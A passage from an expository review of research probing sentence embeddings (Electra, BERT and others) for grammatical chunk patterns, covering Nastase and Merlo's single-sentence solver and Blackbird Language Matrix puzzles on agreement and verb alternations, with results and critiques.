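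Suppose every training sentence has a red or blue tag, and the color depends only on whether the subject is singular or plural. A learner can use the tags to sort the sentences into two groups, but it cannot tell which group is plural unless it also knows that red means plural. Without that knowledge, "red means plural" and "red means singular" predict the tags equally well.

Wang and colleagues call the missing condition separation. For an input x, let D_i(x) be the set of all distributions of the signal that the learner considers possible if the label is i. Separation requires that

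γ = inf KL(D_i(x) ‖ D_j(x)) > 0,

where i is a label that x can have and j is any other label that the learner might predict. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is 0 when they are identical. Between two sets, it is the smallest divergence between a member of one and a member of the other. The learner that doesn't know what the colors mean considers "always red" and "always blue" possible for both labels, so the two sets are the same and γ = 0. When γ is above 0, enough data will identify the labels, provided that the learner's set of classifiers includes the right one and isn't too complex. Without separation, learning the labels can be arbitrarily hard.

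For chunk patterns, the forms of supervision can be ranked by what an unlimited supply of each would establish.

| What the system learns | Example | What unlimited data would establish |
|---|---|---|
| A label | This sentence has pattern 12. | The fourteen groups and their names |
| A same-or-different relation | These two sentences have the same pattern. | The fourteen groups, without names |
| The answer to a further task | This sentence continues the puzzle. | The distinctions that the task requires |
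| A coarse label | This sentence has a plural subject. | Two groups of seven patterns each |
| Nothing | The sentence alone | Only groups that stand out in the embeddings anyway |

The middle rows are not strictly ordered. For example, if a further task depended only on the subject's number, its answers would give no more information than the coarse label.

The ranking is also a poor guide to how much a single example reveals. With fourteen equally common patterns, a label naming the pattern carries 3.8 bits, while a coarse label for the subject's number carries 1 bit. Learning whether two randomly chosen sentences have the same pattern yields only 0.37 bits, because the answer is "different" in thirteen cases out of fourteen. Learning that a sentence does not have pattern 12 yields 0.11 bits. *Learning from Indirect Observations* (2019) proposes a statistical measure of how much different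 kinds of observation reveal, so that researchers can weigh the quality of labels against the cost of collecting them. Coarse labels reveal more per example than random pairs, but enough pairs would separate sentences with one prepositional phrase from sentences with two, which labels for the subject's number could never do.

### One right sentence among eight

Nastase and Merlo used same-or-different relations in their experiment on single sentences. Each question has an input sentence and eight candidates. One candidate is a different sentence with the same chunk pattern as the input, and the other seven have patterns that differ from the input's and from each other's.

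For example, the input might be "The computers with the program of the experiment are broken", and the right candidate might be "The keys to the door of the house are missing". One wrong candidate might be "The computers with the programs of the experiment are broken", which differs from the input only in that "program" is plural. It shares far more words with the input than the right candidate does, so a solver that compared words would choose it.

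For each of the fourteen patterns, the program that builds the questions takes each sentence with that pattern as the input, pairs it with another sentence from the same group, and draws the wrong candidates at random from the other groups. Nastase and Merlo sampled about 4,000 of these questions in French and as many in English, with the input patterns equally represented. In each language they used 2,576 for training, 630 for tuning and 798 for testing.

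The questions were split at random into training and test sets, and all the sentences in each language come from one list of phrases. A phrase such as "The computers" could therefore appear many times in training and again in the test. This makes the test less demanding than the ones in Conneau and colleagues' probing set, where the words that reveal the subject's number never appear in both training and test data.

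### From 768 numbers to five and back

The solver is a small network that takes the input sentence's embedding from a frozen Electra model. It compresses the embedding into a latent vector of five numbers, then expands the latent vector into a new vector of 768 numbers. It answers by choosing the candidate whose embedding is closest to the new vector.

The first step rearranges the 768 numbers of the embedding into a table with 32 rows and 24 columns. To detect local patterns, a convolution then slides kernels, which are 15 by 15 grids of weights, over the table one step at a time. At each position, a kernel multiplies the 225 numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the results. Each kernel fits into 18 positions vertically and 10 horizontally, so it produces 180 numbers. A further layer combines the output of all the kernels into the latent vector.

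The appendix mentions 40 kernels, but the solver's stated total of 106,603 parameters exactly matches 32 kernels. Either way, the solver is about ten times the size of a linear probe with fourteen labels. The narrow latent vector limits how much information gets through, but not how much computation the solver can do on the embedding before that point.

The two-dimensional table comes from Nastase and Merlo's 2023 paper, *Grammatical information in BERT sentence embeddings as two-dimensional arrays*. In a preprint of the 2024 study, they compare an embedding to an audio signal that combines waves of different frequencies, and use the convolution to separate them. They report that reshaping the embeddings in the earlier work made grammatical information easier to extract, and conclude that the embeddings encode patterns periodically, that is, at regular intervals along the list of numbers.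 In a table with 24 columns, numbers 24 places apart in the list are in the same column in adjacent rows, so a kernel can detect a pattern that repeats at that interval.

The method's success is weak evidence for this explanation. The order of the numbers in a transformer's embedding is arbitrary, because one could shuffle the 768 positions, rearrange the network's weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Each kernel also covers 29% of the table, so it may work simply because it combines many numbers. One could test this by putting the 768 numbers in a fixed random order before reshaping them. If the solver did equally well, periodicity would not be the reason for its success.

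The encoder produces a mean μ and a spread σ for each of the five latent numbers, and the solver draws each number at random from a normal distribution with that mean and spread. The decoder expands the five numbers into a 32-by-24 table, which is the predicted embedding.

This architecture resembles a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and restore it. Merlo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), who use the same solver in *Blackbird Language Matrices*, stress that the decoder does not reconstruct its input. It has to produce something close to the embedding of another sentence with the same chunk pattern but different words. Details about the input's particular words are therefore of little use, and the solver does better if it drops them from the latent vector.

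### The loss

Training minimizes a loss with two terms. The first is a margin loss, which compares the predicted embedding ê with the embeddings of the candidates:

max(0, 1 − cos(ê, right candidate) + mean of cos(ê, wrong candidate) over the seven wrong candidates).

If the cosine similarity is 0.9 for the right candidate and averages 0.2 for the wrong ones, the loss is 1 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.3. It reaches 0 only when the right candidate's similarity exceeds the wrong candidates' average by at least 1. The solver can therefore keep learning after it starts to choose correctly.

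Because the loss averages the scores of the wrong candidates, it can stay low even when the solver makes a mistake. Suppose the right candidate scores 0.9 again, six wrong candidates score 0.1, and the seventh scores 0.95. The solver wrongly chooses the seventh, but the mean for the wrong candidates is 0.22 and the loss is 0.32, hardly more than before. A loss that compared the right candidate with each wrong one separately would penalize this mistake more heavily. A high score on the test shows that such cases were rare by the end of training.

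The second term is the KL divergence between the distribution of each latent number and a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and spread 1. For one latent number it is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

This term is 0 when μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every sentence, because the latent number is then pure noise and carries no information about the input. To carry information, a latent number has to depend on the sentence, which makes the term positive. The term therefore discourages the solver from storing details that don't help it choose.

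All the information about structure comes from which candidate counts as correct, since neither term refers to a noun phrase, a plural or a list of fourteen patterns.

### Almost no mistakes with Electra

Nastase and Merlo trained the solver three times for each setting and report the average F1 for the right candidate, which here equals the share of correct choices.

| Embeddings | Further training on whole sentences | F1 |
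|---|---|---|
| Electra, French sentences | None | 0.9992 |
| Electra, English sentences | None | 0.997 |
| BERT, multilingual version | None | 0.91 |
| RoBERTa, multilingual version | None | 0.89 |
| MPNet | For similarity of meaning | 0.669 |
| LaBSE | On pairs of translated sentences | 0.43 |

On 798 test questions, the Electra scores correspond to fewer than one mistake per run in French and between two and three in English. BERT's score corresponds to about 72 mistakes. Even LaBSE scores well above chance (0.125). The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is smaller than the variation between BERT's runs.

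Nastase and Merlo take the results as confirmation that Electra's architecture leads to embeddings that encode structure more explicitly. The comparison doesn't isolate the architecture, though, because the Electra model was trained on English text, while the BERT and RoBERTa models are multilingual. Surprisingly, the English model did slightly better on the French sentences than on the English ones. This may be partly because French determiners show number, as Merlo and colleagues note. The difference between "le" and "les" can reveal whether a noun is plural, whereas the English "the" never changes. A model might preserve such visible differences in its embeddings without having learned much French grammar.

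MPNet and LaBSE had further training to make their vectors useful for comparing sentences by meaning. Nastase and Merlo infer that this training sacrifices structural information, but a low score can also mean that the information is present in a form this solver does not extract.

Merlo and colleagues reran the experiment in 2026 with a different kind of sentence embedding, the average of Electra's token vectors instead of the vector of its first token. They also extended it to patterns of a different type. Besides number agreement, they tested verbs that can arrange their participants in more than one way:

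- Change-of-state verbs, as in "The witch breaks an oath" and "An oath breaks", where the affected thing can become the subject.
- Object-drop verbs, as in "The artist paints this door" and "The artist paints", where the person acting remains the subject.
- Spray/load verbs, as in "The student sprays the paint onto the wall" and "The student sprays the wall with the paint".

The patterns for these verbs include the semantic role of each phrase. The agent is whoever acts, and the theme is what the action affects or moves. Every dataset has 4,004 sentences.

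| Patterns | English | French | Italian | Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | 0.959 | 0.951 | 0.917 | 0.896 |
| Change-of-state verbs | 0.909 | – | 0.960 | – |
| Object-drop verbs | 0.951 | – | 0.975 | – |
| Spray/load verbs, two versions | 0.951 and 0.952 | – | – | – |

The solver can therefore find patterns in the averaged vectors too, including ones that involve meaning as well as form. For agreement in French, its error rate rose from less than 0.1% to about 5%. Averaging may have caused this, but the sentences were also different, since Merlo and colleagues took them from their language puzzles. The verb results are harder to compare with the rest because each verb dataset has only seven patterns. As described, the experiment needs seven wrong candidates whose patterns all differ from the input's and from one another, which would take eight patterns.

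### Changing one latent number at a time

A high score doesn't show what the latent vector contains. Nastase and Merlo first plotted the latent vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighboring points close together. The vectors formed distinct clusters, one for each chunk pattern, even where two patterns differed only in whether one phrase was singular or plural.

They then used latent traversal to test what each latent number does. They encoded each test sentence and replaced one of its five latent numbers with ten different values in turn, all from the range found in training, while keeping the other four fixed. The decoder produced an embedding for each value, and they recorded which patterns the solver now confused.

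Changing the first latent number made the solver confuse patterns that differ in whether the second prepositional phrase is singular or plural, such as "of the experiment" and "of the experiments". Changing the second or third made it confuse patterns with singular and plural subjects. The solver thus relies on particular latent numbers for particular grammatical distinctions, but not one to one, since two of the five numbers affect the subject.

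Merlo and colleagues found similar effects for English change-of-state verbs. Lowering the first latent number made the solver confuse subjects that act with subjects that undergo the action, and raising it caused the opposite confusion. It also affected the distinction between active and passive verbs, which is closely tied to the subject's role. The fifth number affected the distinction between phrases that name the agent, such as "by the witch", and other prepositional phrases, such as "within seconds". Some of the other latent numbers had no informative effect.

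Latent traversal is an intervention, so it gives causal evidence that the solver's choice depends on certain features of its latent vector. It does not show that Electra itself uses those features.

### How much the answer sets give away

Nastase and Merlo write that the system gets no direct information about which characteristics of the answer are relevant. This is true of any single question, but the full set of questions contains nearly all the information that labels would provide.

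Having the same chunk pattern is an equivalence relation. Every sentence has the same pattern as itself. If A has the same pattern as B, then B has the same pattern as A, and if B also has the same pattern as C, then so does A. The relation therefore divides the sentences into non-overlapping groups. Someone who knew, for every pair of sentences, whether their patterns were the same could sort the sentences into fourteen piles without knowing any grammar. The piles would be the same groups that a researcher's labels define, but without the names.

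The names contain very little information. There are 14!, or about 87 billion, ways to assign fourteen names to fourteen piles, so specifying the right one takes log₂ 14! ≈ 36 bits, while labels for the 2,576 training inputs would take about 9,800 bits. One labeled example from each pile would supply all the names and turn the trained solver into an ordinary classifier. Given a new sentence, the solver would choose among the fourteen examples, and the sentence would get the chosen example's label.

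A single question leads to the same conclusion. Learning which of eight candidates is right gives the solver up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits, compared with log₂ 14 = 3.8 for a label. The question itself contains the other 0.8 bits. The eight candidates have eight different patterns, and the input must have one of them, which rules out the other six of the 14. Someone who could already recognize the candidates' patterns would gain these log₂(14/8) = 0.8 bits before learning the answer, and the remaining 3 from the answer. At the start of training, the solver cannot recognize the patterns, so it gets the information only as relations between sentences.

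In practice, the training questions reveal only some of these relations. Each pattern has 184 questions, and each question links one pair of sentences with that pattern. In the 2026 version, the full collection of agreement sentences has 14,336 members, an average of 1,024 per pattern, and joining a group of that size would take at least 1,023 links. The solver must therefore generalize to unseen sentences, using whatever the embeddings of linked sentences have in common. A classifier trained on 184 labeled sentences per pattern also has to generalize in this way.

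The design therefore doesn't name the patterns, but it still specifies the boundaries between them. If Electra's embeddings grouped sentences differently, for example by subject number alone, the training would still push the solver to make the finer distinctions. Weaker supervision, as in Michael, Botha and Tenney's clustering probe, leaves the system more freedom to form its own groups.

### Patterns assembled from parts

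Nastase and Merlo describe their method as a kind of probe. They say that indirect supervision and variation in the data help to avoid, "at least partly", the objections to probes based on classification.

The variation in words offers some protection, because the solver cannot succeed by matching vocabulary when the right candidate is a different sentence and a wrong one may share most of its words with the input. Researchers can also examine the latent vector, which an ordinary linear probe lacks, to see which patterns end up close together and which distinctions disappear when one of its numbers changes.

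However, these benefits come from the choice of candidates and the narrow latent vector, and a direct probe could have both. A researcher could put five latent numbers in front of a layer with fourteen outputs and test the probe on new vocabulary. Withholding the names also does not by itself prevent memorization. A solver with more than 100,000 adjustable values could learn that "The computers" goes with other plural subjects, much as a probe could learn that it goes with a plural label. The solver could also rely on a feature that accompanies the pattern. If all sentences with the same pattern have a similar length, length helps to identify the right candidate just as it would help to predict the label.

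Nastase and Merlo acknowledge another limitation, which is that the solver may assemble the chunk pattern from finer-grained information in the embedding. That information is probably available. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) used a linear probe to measure how much BERT's word vectors reveal about number. For nouns and verbs, the vectors removed nearly 100% of the uncertainty in every layer. When the experimenters hid the verb from BERT, information about its number built up over the first seven layers, so BERT must have inferred it from the surrounding words. These results show that number is easy to find in BERT's vectors for individual words, but they do not cover sentence embeddings.

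A solver could identify any of the fourteen chunk patterns by reading a few such facts from an embedding: whether the subject is singular or plural, how many prepositional phrases there are, and whether the noun in each is singular or plural. It would not need to find the pattern itself there. The embedding could store these facts separately, without representing their sequence, and the solver could learn to combine them because the training rewards it for doing so.

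The latent traversals fit this explanation well. When one latent value changes, the solver loses a specific distinction, such as the number of the second prepositional phrase, but keeps others, as one would expect if it handled the parts of a pattern separately. But the solver creates the latent vector itself, so the traversals don't show how Electra's embedding stores the same information. An embedding that represented whole patterns could lead to a score of 0.9992, and so could one that held only the parts.

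## Language puzzles with contrasting answers

In the experiment on single sentences, the right candidate always has the same chunk pattern as the input, so the answers nearly label the patterns. A Blackbird Language Matrix (BLM) provides less direct supervision. It is a puzzle of seven sentences that follow hidden rules, and the solver must choose the eighth from a contrasting answer set. In the agreement puzzle, the right answer has a chunk pattern that none of the seven sentences has. The solver is meant to find it by working out how the patterns change from one sentence to the next.

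### From Raven's matrices to sentences

The puzzles imitate Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual intelligence test from 1938. The test-taker sees a grid of pictures with the last one missing and has to pick it from several similar ones. In an example from Merlo and colleagues, a red dot moves one place clockwise with each step to the right, and a blue square moves one place anticlockwise with each step down. The answer has to continue both movements. According to a 1990 study by Carpenter, Just and Shell, people first identify the objects and their attributes, such as the dot and its position, and then look for the rules that connect them.

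In a BLM the objects are phrases, and their attributes are properties such as grammatical number or semantic role. Merlo, Samo and colleagues (2023), in *Building structured synthetic datasets*, gave the puzzles a formal definition, which the 2026 paper restates in slightly different letters. A BLM task has four parts:

(LP, C, A, a_c).

LP is the linguistic phenomenon, C is the context (the seven sentences), A is the answer set, and a_c is the one correct answer in A. The task is to find a_c given C. A grammar defines the phenomenon:

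G = (O, F, E, I, L).

Here O is the set of objects, F is the set of their features, and L is the vocabulary. E contains the external rules, which are visible in the sentences, and I contains the internal rules, which are not. For agreement, an external rule is that the subject and verb match in number, and an internal rule is that they are neighbors in the grammatical tree, however many words separate them.

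The last set of rules, R, turns separate sentences into a sequence. Alternation cycles through the values of a feature, as in singular, plural, singular, plural. Progression increases something countable, such as the number of phrases. Every wrong candidate breaks at least one rule from E, I or R. The size of the answer set depends on how many aspects of the phenomenon the researchers want to test.

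BLMs have larger answer sets than BLiMP, a well-known collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other differs from it by a word or two. The wrong answer a model chooses in a BLM indicates which rule it missed, whereas an error in BLiMP shows only that the model failed on that pair.

### The agreement puzzle, line by line

The main puzzle concerns subject–verb agreement. Merlo and colleagues use the term "attractors" for the nouns between the subject and the verb, because these nouns can draw the verb into agreeing with them instead of with the subject.

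| Line | Sentence | Subject and verb | First attractor | Second attractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer with the program is broken. | Singular | Singular | – |
| 2 | The computers with the program are broken. | Plural | Singular | – |
| 3 | The computer with the programs is broken. | Singular | Plural | – |
| 4 | The computers with the programs are broken. | Plural | Plural | – |
| 5 | The computer with the program of the experiment is broken. | Singular | Singular | Singular |
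| 6 | The computers with the program of the experiment are broken. | Plural | Singular | Singular |
| 7 | The computer with the programs of the experiment is broken. | Singular | Plural | Singular |
| 8 | ? | ? | ? | ? |

The subject changes number on every line, so it must be plural on line 8. The first attractor changes number every two lines and has just become plural on line 7, so it stays plural. Lines 1 to 4 have one attractor and lines 5 to 7 have two, so line 8 should also have two. The second attractor has been singular each time. The verb must agree with the subject, so it is plural too. The answer is "The computers with the programs of the experiment are broken."

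The second attractor is the least certain part of this reasoning. Lines 1 to 4 cover every combination of number possible with one attractor, but lines 5 to 8 cover only four of the eight possible with two. The second attractor is singular in all four, so a solver has to assume that it stays singular.

The other candidates each fail differently. All eight have a plural subject, so the subject's number alone doesn't rule out any of them.

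| Wrong candidate | What it breaks | What choosing it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The computers with the programs and the experiment are broken. | The second attractor is joined by "and" instead of depending on the first | The solver counts nouns but ignores how they are connected |
| The computers with the programs are broken. | Number of attractors | It has missed the change from one attractor to two |
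| The computers with the program of the experiment are broken. | Number of the first attractor | It has missed the change every two lines |
| The computers with the programs of the experiments are broken. | Number of the second attractor | It has missed that this noun stays singular |
| The computers with the programs of the experiments is broken. | Agreement, and number of the second attractor | It accepts a verb that agrees with no noun in the sentence |
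| The computers with the program of the experiments is broken. | Agreement, and number of both attractors | It makes the verb agree with the first attractor |
| The computers with the programs of the experiment is broken. | Agreement | It makes the verb agree with the nearest noun |

The candidates with the wrong number of attractors, or with an attractor that is wrongly singular or plural, are sequence errors. They are grammatical but don't continue the puzzle's sequence. The last three candidates are grammatical errors. The candidate with "and" belongs to neither group.

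In the 2023 version, the answer set had six candidates. Only one had an agreement error, and some of the wrong answers had a singular subject. Nastase and Merlo introduced the eight-candidate version in 2024 to separate mistakes about grammar from mistakes about the sequence.

### The same form with different roles

Agreement depends on grammatical form, but the puzzles on spray/load verbs also involve meaning, because phrases of the same form play different roles in them. In an example from Nastase and Merlo, the buyer is the agent, the tools are the theme, and the bags are the location.

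| Line | Sentence | Role of the subject | Roles of the other phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The buyer can load the tools in bags. | Agent | Theme, location |
| 2 | The tools were loaded by the buyer. | Theme | Agent |
| 3 | The tools were loaded in bags by the buyer. | Theme | Location, agent |
| 4 | The tools were loaded in bags. | Theme | Location |
| 5 | Bags were loaded by the buyer. | Location | Agent |
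| 6 | Bags were loaded with the tools by the buyer. | Location | Theme, agent |
| 7 | Bags were loaded with the tools. | Location | Theme |
| 8 | ? | ? | ? |

Lines 2 and 5 have the same form: a noun phrase, a passive verb and a phrase with "by". The subject is the thing that moves in line 2 and the place where it ends up in line 5. The tools are the direct object of line 1, and lines 2 to 4 show that they can become the subject of a passive sentence, as a direct object should. Lines 5 to 7 show that the bags can too, which suggests that they can also be a direct object. The answer is therefore "The buyer can load bags with the tools." A second template runs in the opposite direction, from "load bags with the tools" to "load the tools in bags".

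This answer set has eight wrong candidates. Four have the wrong syntactic form, such as "The buyer can load bags the tools", which lacks a preposition. One, "The buyer can load bags under the tools", has the wrong preposition. The remaining three give the phrases the wrong roles, as in "Bags can load the buyer with the tools".

Change-of-state verbs lead to a simpler kind of role error. The context of one puzzle begins with "The witch breaks an oath within seconds", goes through several passive versions, and ends with "An oath breaks within seconds". The right answer is "An oath breaks by chance", and one of the wrong candidates is "The witch breaks by chance". That candidate has the right form, but its subject is the agent instead of the thing that breaks. For object-drop verbs, such as "paint", the agent is the subject of the right answer ("The artist paints"). The English puzzles for both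 kinds of verb use the same eight types of candidate, so the type that is right for "break" is wrong for "paint", and vice versa.

Merlo and colleagues have built BLMs for seven phenomena, mostly in English, French, Italian and Romanian. Besides the phenomena above, the BLMs cover verbs of motion such as "roll", the sequence of tenses in Italian conditional sentences, and a mixture of tense and agreement.

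### Making and checking the sentences

Linguists write each template by hand, which takes time and expertise. They then fill it with phrases from a small set of seed sentences. The French agreement seeds come from a 2002 psychology experiment by Franck, Vigliocco and Nicol on agreement errors. That experiment supplied the beginnings of sentences, such as "L'ordinateur avec le programme de l'expérience", and the linguists completed them. Native or near-native speakers translated the French seeds into English, Italian and Romanian.

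For the spray/load puzzles, the linguists selected 30 verbs from VerbNet, a database of English verb classes. They looked for natural examples of each verb, preferably in Amazon product reviews. One review contained the sentence "I spritz the fish with low-fat oil".

To get more words, the researchers then hid a word or phrase in a seed sentence, had a language model such as DistilBERT or CamemBERT propose replacements, and kept the ones that made sense. For each spray/load verb, they chose five agents, five themes and five locations. To avoid favoring the model whose embeddings they planned to test, they used a different one for this step.

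The researchers checked the seeds and the replacements, but they report ratings only for the "roll" sentences. Raters who had not worked on the data judged 1,920 sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages ranged from 4.30 to 4.75 for grammar and from 3.55 to 4.54 for meaning, depending on the rater, the kind of sentence and the model used to propose the words. Some sentences were grammatical but meaningless. For example, both raters gave "The numbers rolled into a pillow" 5 for grammar and 1 for meaning.

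Each puzzle comes in three lexical types, which differ in how much the words vary between its sentences.

- In type I, the same words recur throughout, as in the puzzle about computers.
- In type II, the variation is slight. In the agreement puzzles, one word changes from sentence to sentence. In the spray/load puzzles, the verb stays the same and the other phrases change.
- In type III, the sentences come from different puzzles and share few words, if any.

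One type III agreement puzzle in French begins with sentences about a history talk that started late, officials who will resign, and a successful exhibition of paintings. The correct answer says that the friends of the owners of a villa were sleeping on the beach. It fits because "friends" and "owners" are plural, "villa" is singular, and the verb is plural. The lines of a type III puzzle share only their grammar, so solvers can't follow a noun from line to line and watch its ending change, as they can in type I.

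### A baseline and a two-level solver

All the solvers take frozen sentence embeddings as input, as in the single-sentence experiment. The simplest baseline, a feed-forward network, joins the embeddings of the seven context sentences into one vector of 7 × 768 = 5,376 numbers and passes it through three layers, which output 2,688, 2,688 and 768 numbers. The last output is a predicted embedding for the missing sentence, and the network chooses the candidate whose embedding scores highest against it.

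The baseline's loss is

Σ max(0, 1 − score of the right candidate + score of the wrong candidate),

summed over the wrong candidates. Unlike the averaged loss in the single-sentence experiment, it compares the right candidate with each wrong one separately.

The baseline has about 24 million parameters, and the two-level solver has 178,126. The researchers usually gave the baseline only 2,000 training puzzles, a fifth of which they set aside for tuning. The two-level solver divides the work as Carpenter, Just and Shell described, first identifying what is in each sentence and then looking for the rules of the sequence.

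1. The sentence level is the small network from the single-sentence experiment. It compresses each of the seven embeddings into a latent vector of five numbers.
2. The task level receives the seven latent vectors as a table of 35 numbers. It compresses the table into another latent vector of five numbers, which has to represent the whole puzzle.
3. A decoder expands these five numbers into a predicted embedding of 768 numbers, and the solver chooses the candidate closest to it.

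Both levels train together on a combined loss:

L = L_sentence(s₁) + … + L_sentence(s₇) + L_task.

The task loss and the sentence loss both have the same two terms as the loss in the single-sentence experiment, a margin and a penalty on the information in the latent vector. The sentence loss also needs a right answer and wrong candidates for every context sentence, and the solver has to find these within the puzzle.

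The seven context sentences all have different patterns, so none can serve as an example of another's pattern. The right answer for each sentence is therefore the sentence itself, and the other six are the wrong candidates. As a result, the sentence level learns to compress a sentence and restore it well enough to tell it from the other six.

Nastase and Merlo suspect that this weakens the training signal. In the single-sentence experiment, the right candidate had different words from the input, so the solver had to find a deeper similarity between them. When the right candidate is the input itself, the solver can use the shared words to identify it. This does little harm in types I and II, because the other six sentences contain nearly the same words and differ mainly in their chunk pattern. In type III, any word from the input is enough to identify the right candidate. A solver that restores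 "exhibition" can distinguish that sentence from the one about officials without detecting whether anything is plural.

### Results by lexical type

Nastase and Merlo compared the two-level solver with a one-level solver, which compresses the seven embeddings together without first compressing each one. Both solvers used Electra's first-token embeddings. The table gives the average F1 over three runs for the French agreement puzzles and for one of the two English spray/load templates. Guessing would score 0.125 on agreement and 0.111 on spray/load.

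| Training type | Test type | Agreement, one level | Agreement, two levels | Spray/load, one level | Spray/load, two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | I | 0.929 | 0.935 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| I | II | 0.899 | 0.908 | 0.907 | 0.912 |
| I | III | 0.662 | 0.871 | 0.809 | 0.804 |
| II | I | 0.948 | 0.974 | 0.989 | 0.996 |
| II | II | 0.879 | 0.904 | 0.979 | 0.984 |
| II | III | 0.713 | 0.891 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
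| III | I | 0.851 | 0.611 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| III | II | 0.815 | 0.620 | 0.977 | 0.986 |
| III | III | 0.779 | 0.602 | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The two-level solver gains most on agreement puzzles with unfamiliar combinations of words. After training on type I, it gets about 13% of the type III puzzles wrong, compared with about 34% for the one-level solver. It also does better on type III puzzles after training on type I or II than either solver does after training on type III. Nastase and Merlo conclude that chunk information can be separated from other information in the embedding, because a solver that learned to extract it from puzzles with little variation could still extract it when the words varied much more.

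On spray/load puzzles, the one-level solver did well and the second level added little. In the other spray/load template, the two-level solver did better than the one-level solver in six of the nine combinations, equally well in one and slightly worse in two.

The two-level solver's scores fell to about 0.6 when it was trained on type III agreement puzzles, and they varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 0.12. Nastase and Merlo attribute this to the weak signal at the sentence level, but their explanation should also apply to the spray/load puzzles, where the solver likewise uses each sentence as its own right answer. Yet the two-level solver trained on type III spray/load puzzles scored 0.989 on new puzzles of that type. Perhaps spray/load sentences differ so much in form that even a superficial compression preserves what the task needs, whereas agreement sentences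 may differ only in the number of one noun. Nastase and Merlo planned to test their explanation by training the sentence level separately first.

The 2026 results make the explanation less certain. Merlo and colleagues kept the same design, in which each sentence is its own right answer, but used averaged token vectors from Electra and from the original GPT, a generative model that OpenAI released in 2018. The two-level solver outperformed the feed-forward baseline on agreement and object-drop puzzles when they trained or tested it on type III. This shows that the two-level design can benefit from varied words, but both the embeddings and the baseline differ from those in the 2024 comparison, so it's unclear which change mattered.

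More varied training data did not reliably help the feed-forward baseline. In 2023, Merlo, Samo and colleagues tested it with BERT embeddings on an earlier spray/load dataset. Training on types II and III gave better results when they used all the available data, but type II worked best when each type had the same amount. In 2026, with 2,000 training puzzles of each type, training on type I often gave the best results on agreement, even when the test puzzles were of the other types. On spray/load, the baseline did worst when it trained on type I and was tested on type III, although its F1 was still above 0.40. Results were weakest for Romanian among the four agreement languages.

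### Which wrong answers the solvers choose

In the agreement puzzles, most of the mistakes in both 2024 and 2026 were sequence errors. The 2026 baseline mainly chose sentences in which one of the attractors had the wrong number. These sentences obey the agreement rule but do not continue the sequence. With GPT embeddings, the baseline also made true agreement errors, which were a small but widespread share, and the two-level solver made far fewer of them. In 2024, the second level reduced errors of all kinds, especially sequence errors, except after training on type III.

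Merlo and colleagues conclude that the solvers have learned the grammar but not the logic of the sequence. The answer set complicates this conclusion, because two of the three grammatical errors also break the sequence. The candidate "The computers with the program of the experiments is broken" has three mistakes: a singular verb, a singular first attractor and a plural second one. A solver that had learned only the sequence could therefore reject it. The fairest comparison is between candidates that differ from the right answer in the grammatical number of a single word. Two of these change an attractor, which is a sequence error, and one changes the verb, which is a grammatical error. If solvers rarely choose the candidate with only the verb changed, that is better evidence that they have learned the grammar than a low total for all three grammatical errors.

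With change-of-state and object-drop verbs, the most common mistake in English was giving the subject the wrong role. The solver correctly chose an intransitive sentence, but one like "The student broke" instead of "The vase broke", even though the last line of the context shows the right kind of subject. Merlo and colleagues relate this mistake to people's well-documented tendency to take the first noun phrase of a sentence as the agent. The Italian solvers made a wider range of mistakes about meaning, but they had largely learned when to use "si", the small reflexive-like word that accompanies many Italian verbs of this kind.

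How the role error is classified affects the overall conclusion. Merlo and colleagues call it a semantic error when they discuss the baseline but a sequence error when they discuss the two-level solver, and they write that the remaining mistakes are mostly "extra-grammatical sequence mistakes". That description is fair for agreement but harder to accept for "The student broke", because the grammar of "break" determines which participant can be its subject, and the puzzle is designed to test this.

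Spray/load presents a similar difficulty. When the baseline was trained on type I and tested on type III, it mostly chose candidates with a missing preposition, an extra one or the wrong one. Merlo and colleagues describe these as grammatically correct sentences that fail to continue the sequence. But in their own template they classify missing and extra prepositions as violations of syntactic form, and "The buyer can load bags the tools" is not good English. In the other training conditions, errors about roles were more prominent.

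### What the embeddings contribute

To solve a BLM, a solver must track the same properties across sentences. Merlo and colleagues connect this with systematicity, the regular way in which the parts of a language combine. They compare it to a system of equations, whose solution must satisfy all the equations at once. Since the two-level solver does well after reducing each sentence to five numbers, they infer that it detects the relevant chunks, their properties and the regularities that connect them across sentences.

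Plots of the latent vectors support part of this. In the agreement puzzles, the latent vectors are less neatly separated by chunk pattern than in the single-sentence experiment, but clearly separated by the number of the subject and verb, which is the property the puzzle focuses on. In the spray/load puzzles, the two closest groups are sentences like "The tools were loaded by the buyer" and "Bags were loaded by the buyer". The solver separates them by role even though they have the same form.

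Electra converts each sentence into a vector separately and never processes the sequence, so the regularities across sentences cannot come from the embeddings. The solver learns the rules of the sequence from its 2,000 training puzzles. The embeddings can help by being consistent. If they represent plural subjects similarly across sentences with different words, a small network can learn a rule about plural subjects that works for all of them. The results are therefore evidence of systematic structure in the embeddings only in the sense of this consistency, and only if the answer sets contain no shortcut that identifies the right candidate without it.

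In these experiments, the small solver makes the sequence errors, since it has to continue the sequence after the language model has finished processing. Merlo and colleagues suggest that language models identify the formal properties of language well but struggle with the logic of the puzzle. Testing whether they struggle with the logic would require experiments in which a language model solves the whole puzzle.

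### The puzzles as prompts

A generative model can attempt a BLM without a separate solver. The researcher puts the seven sentences and the candidate answers into a prompt and asks the model to choose. This tests the model's behavior without inspecting its vectors or training a network to interpret them. A right answer shows that the model can combine the grammar and the sequence, but not how it represents either. The model can also fail because it misinterprets the instructions.

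Merlo and colleagues made Italian puzzles on tense, and others that combine tense and agreement. They tested only ChatGPT on these puzzles, giving it a few examples first. In the combined puzzles, the model has to track tense, mood, number and gender across sentences like "If you are good, regardless of the circumstances, then you will be rich." The phrase "regardless of the circumstances" increases the distance between the parts that have to match.

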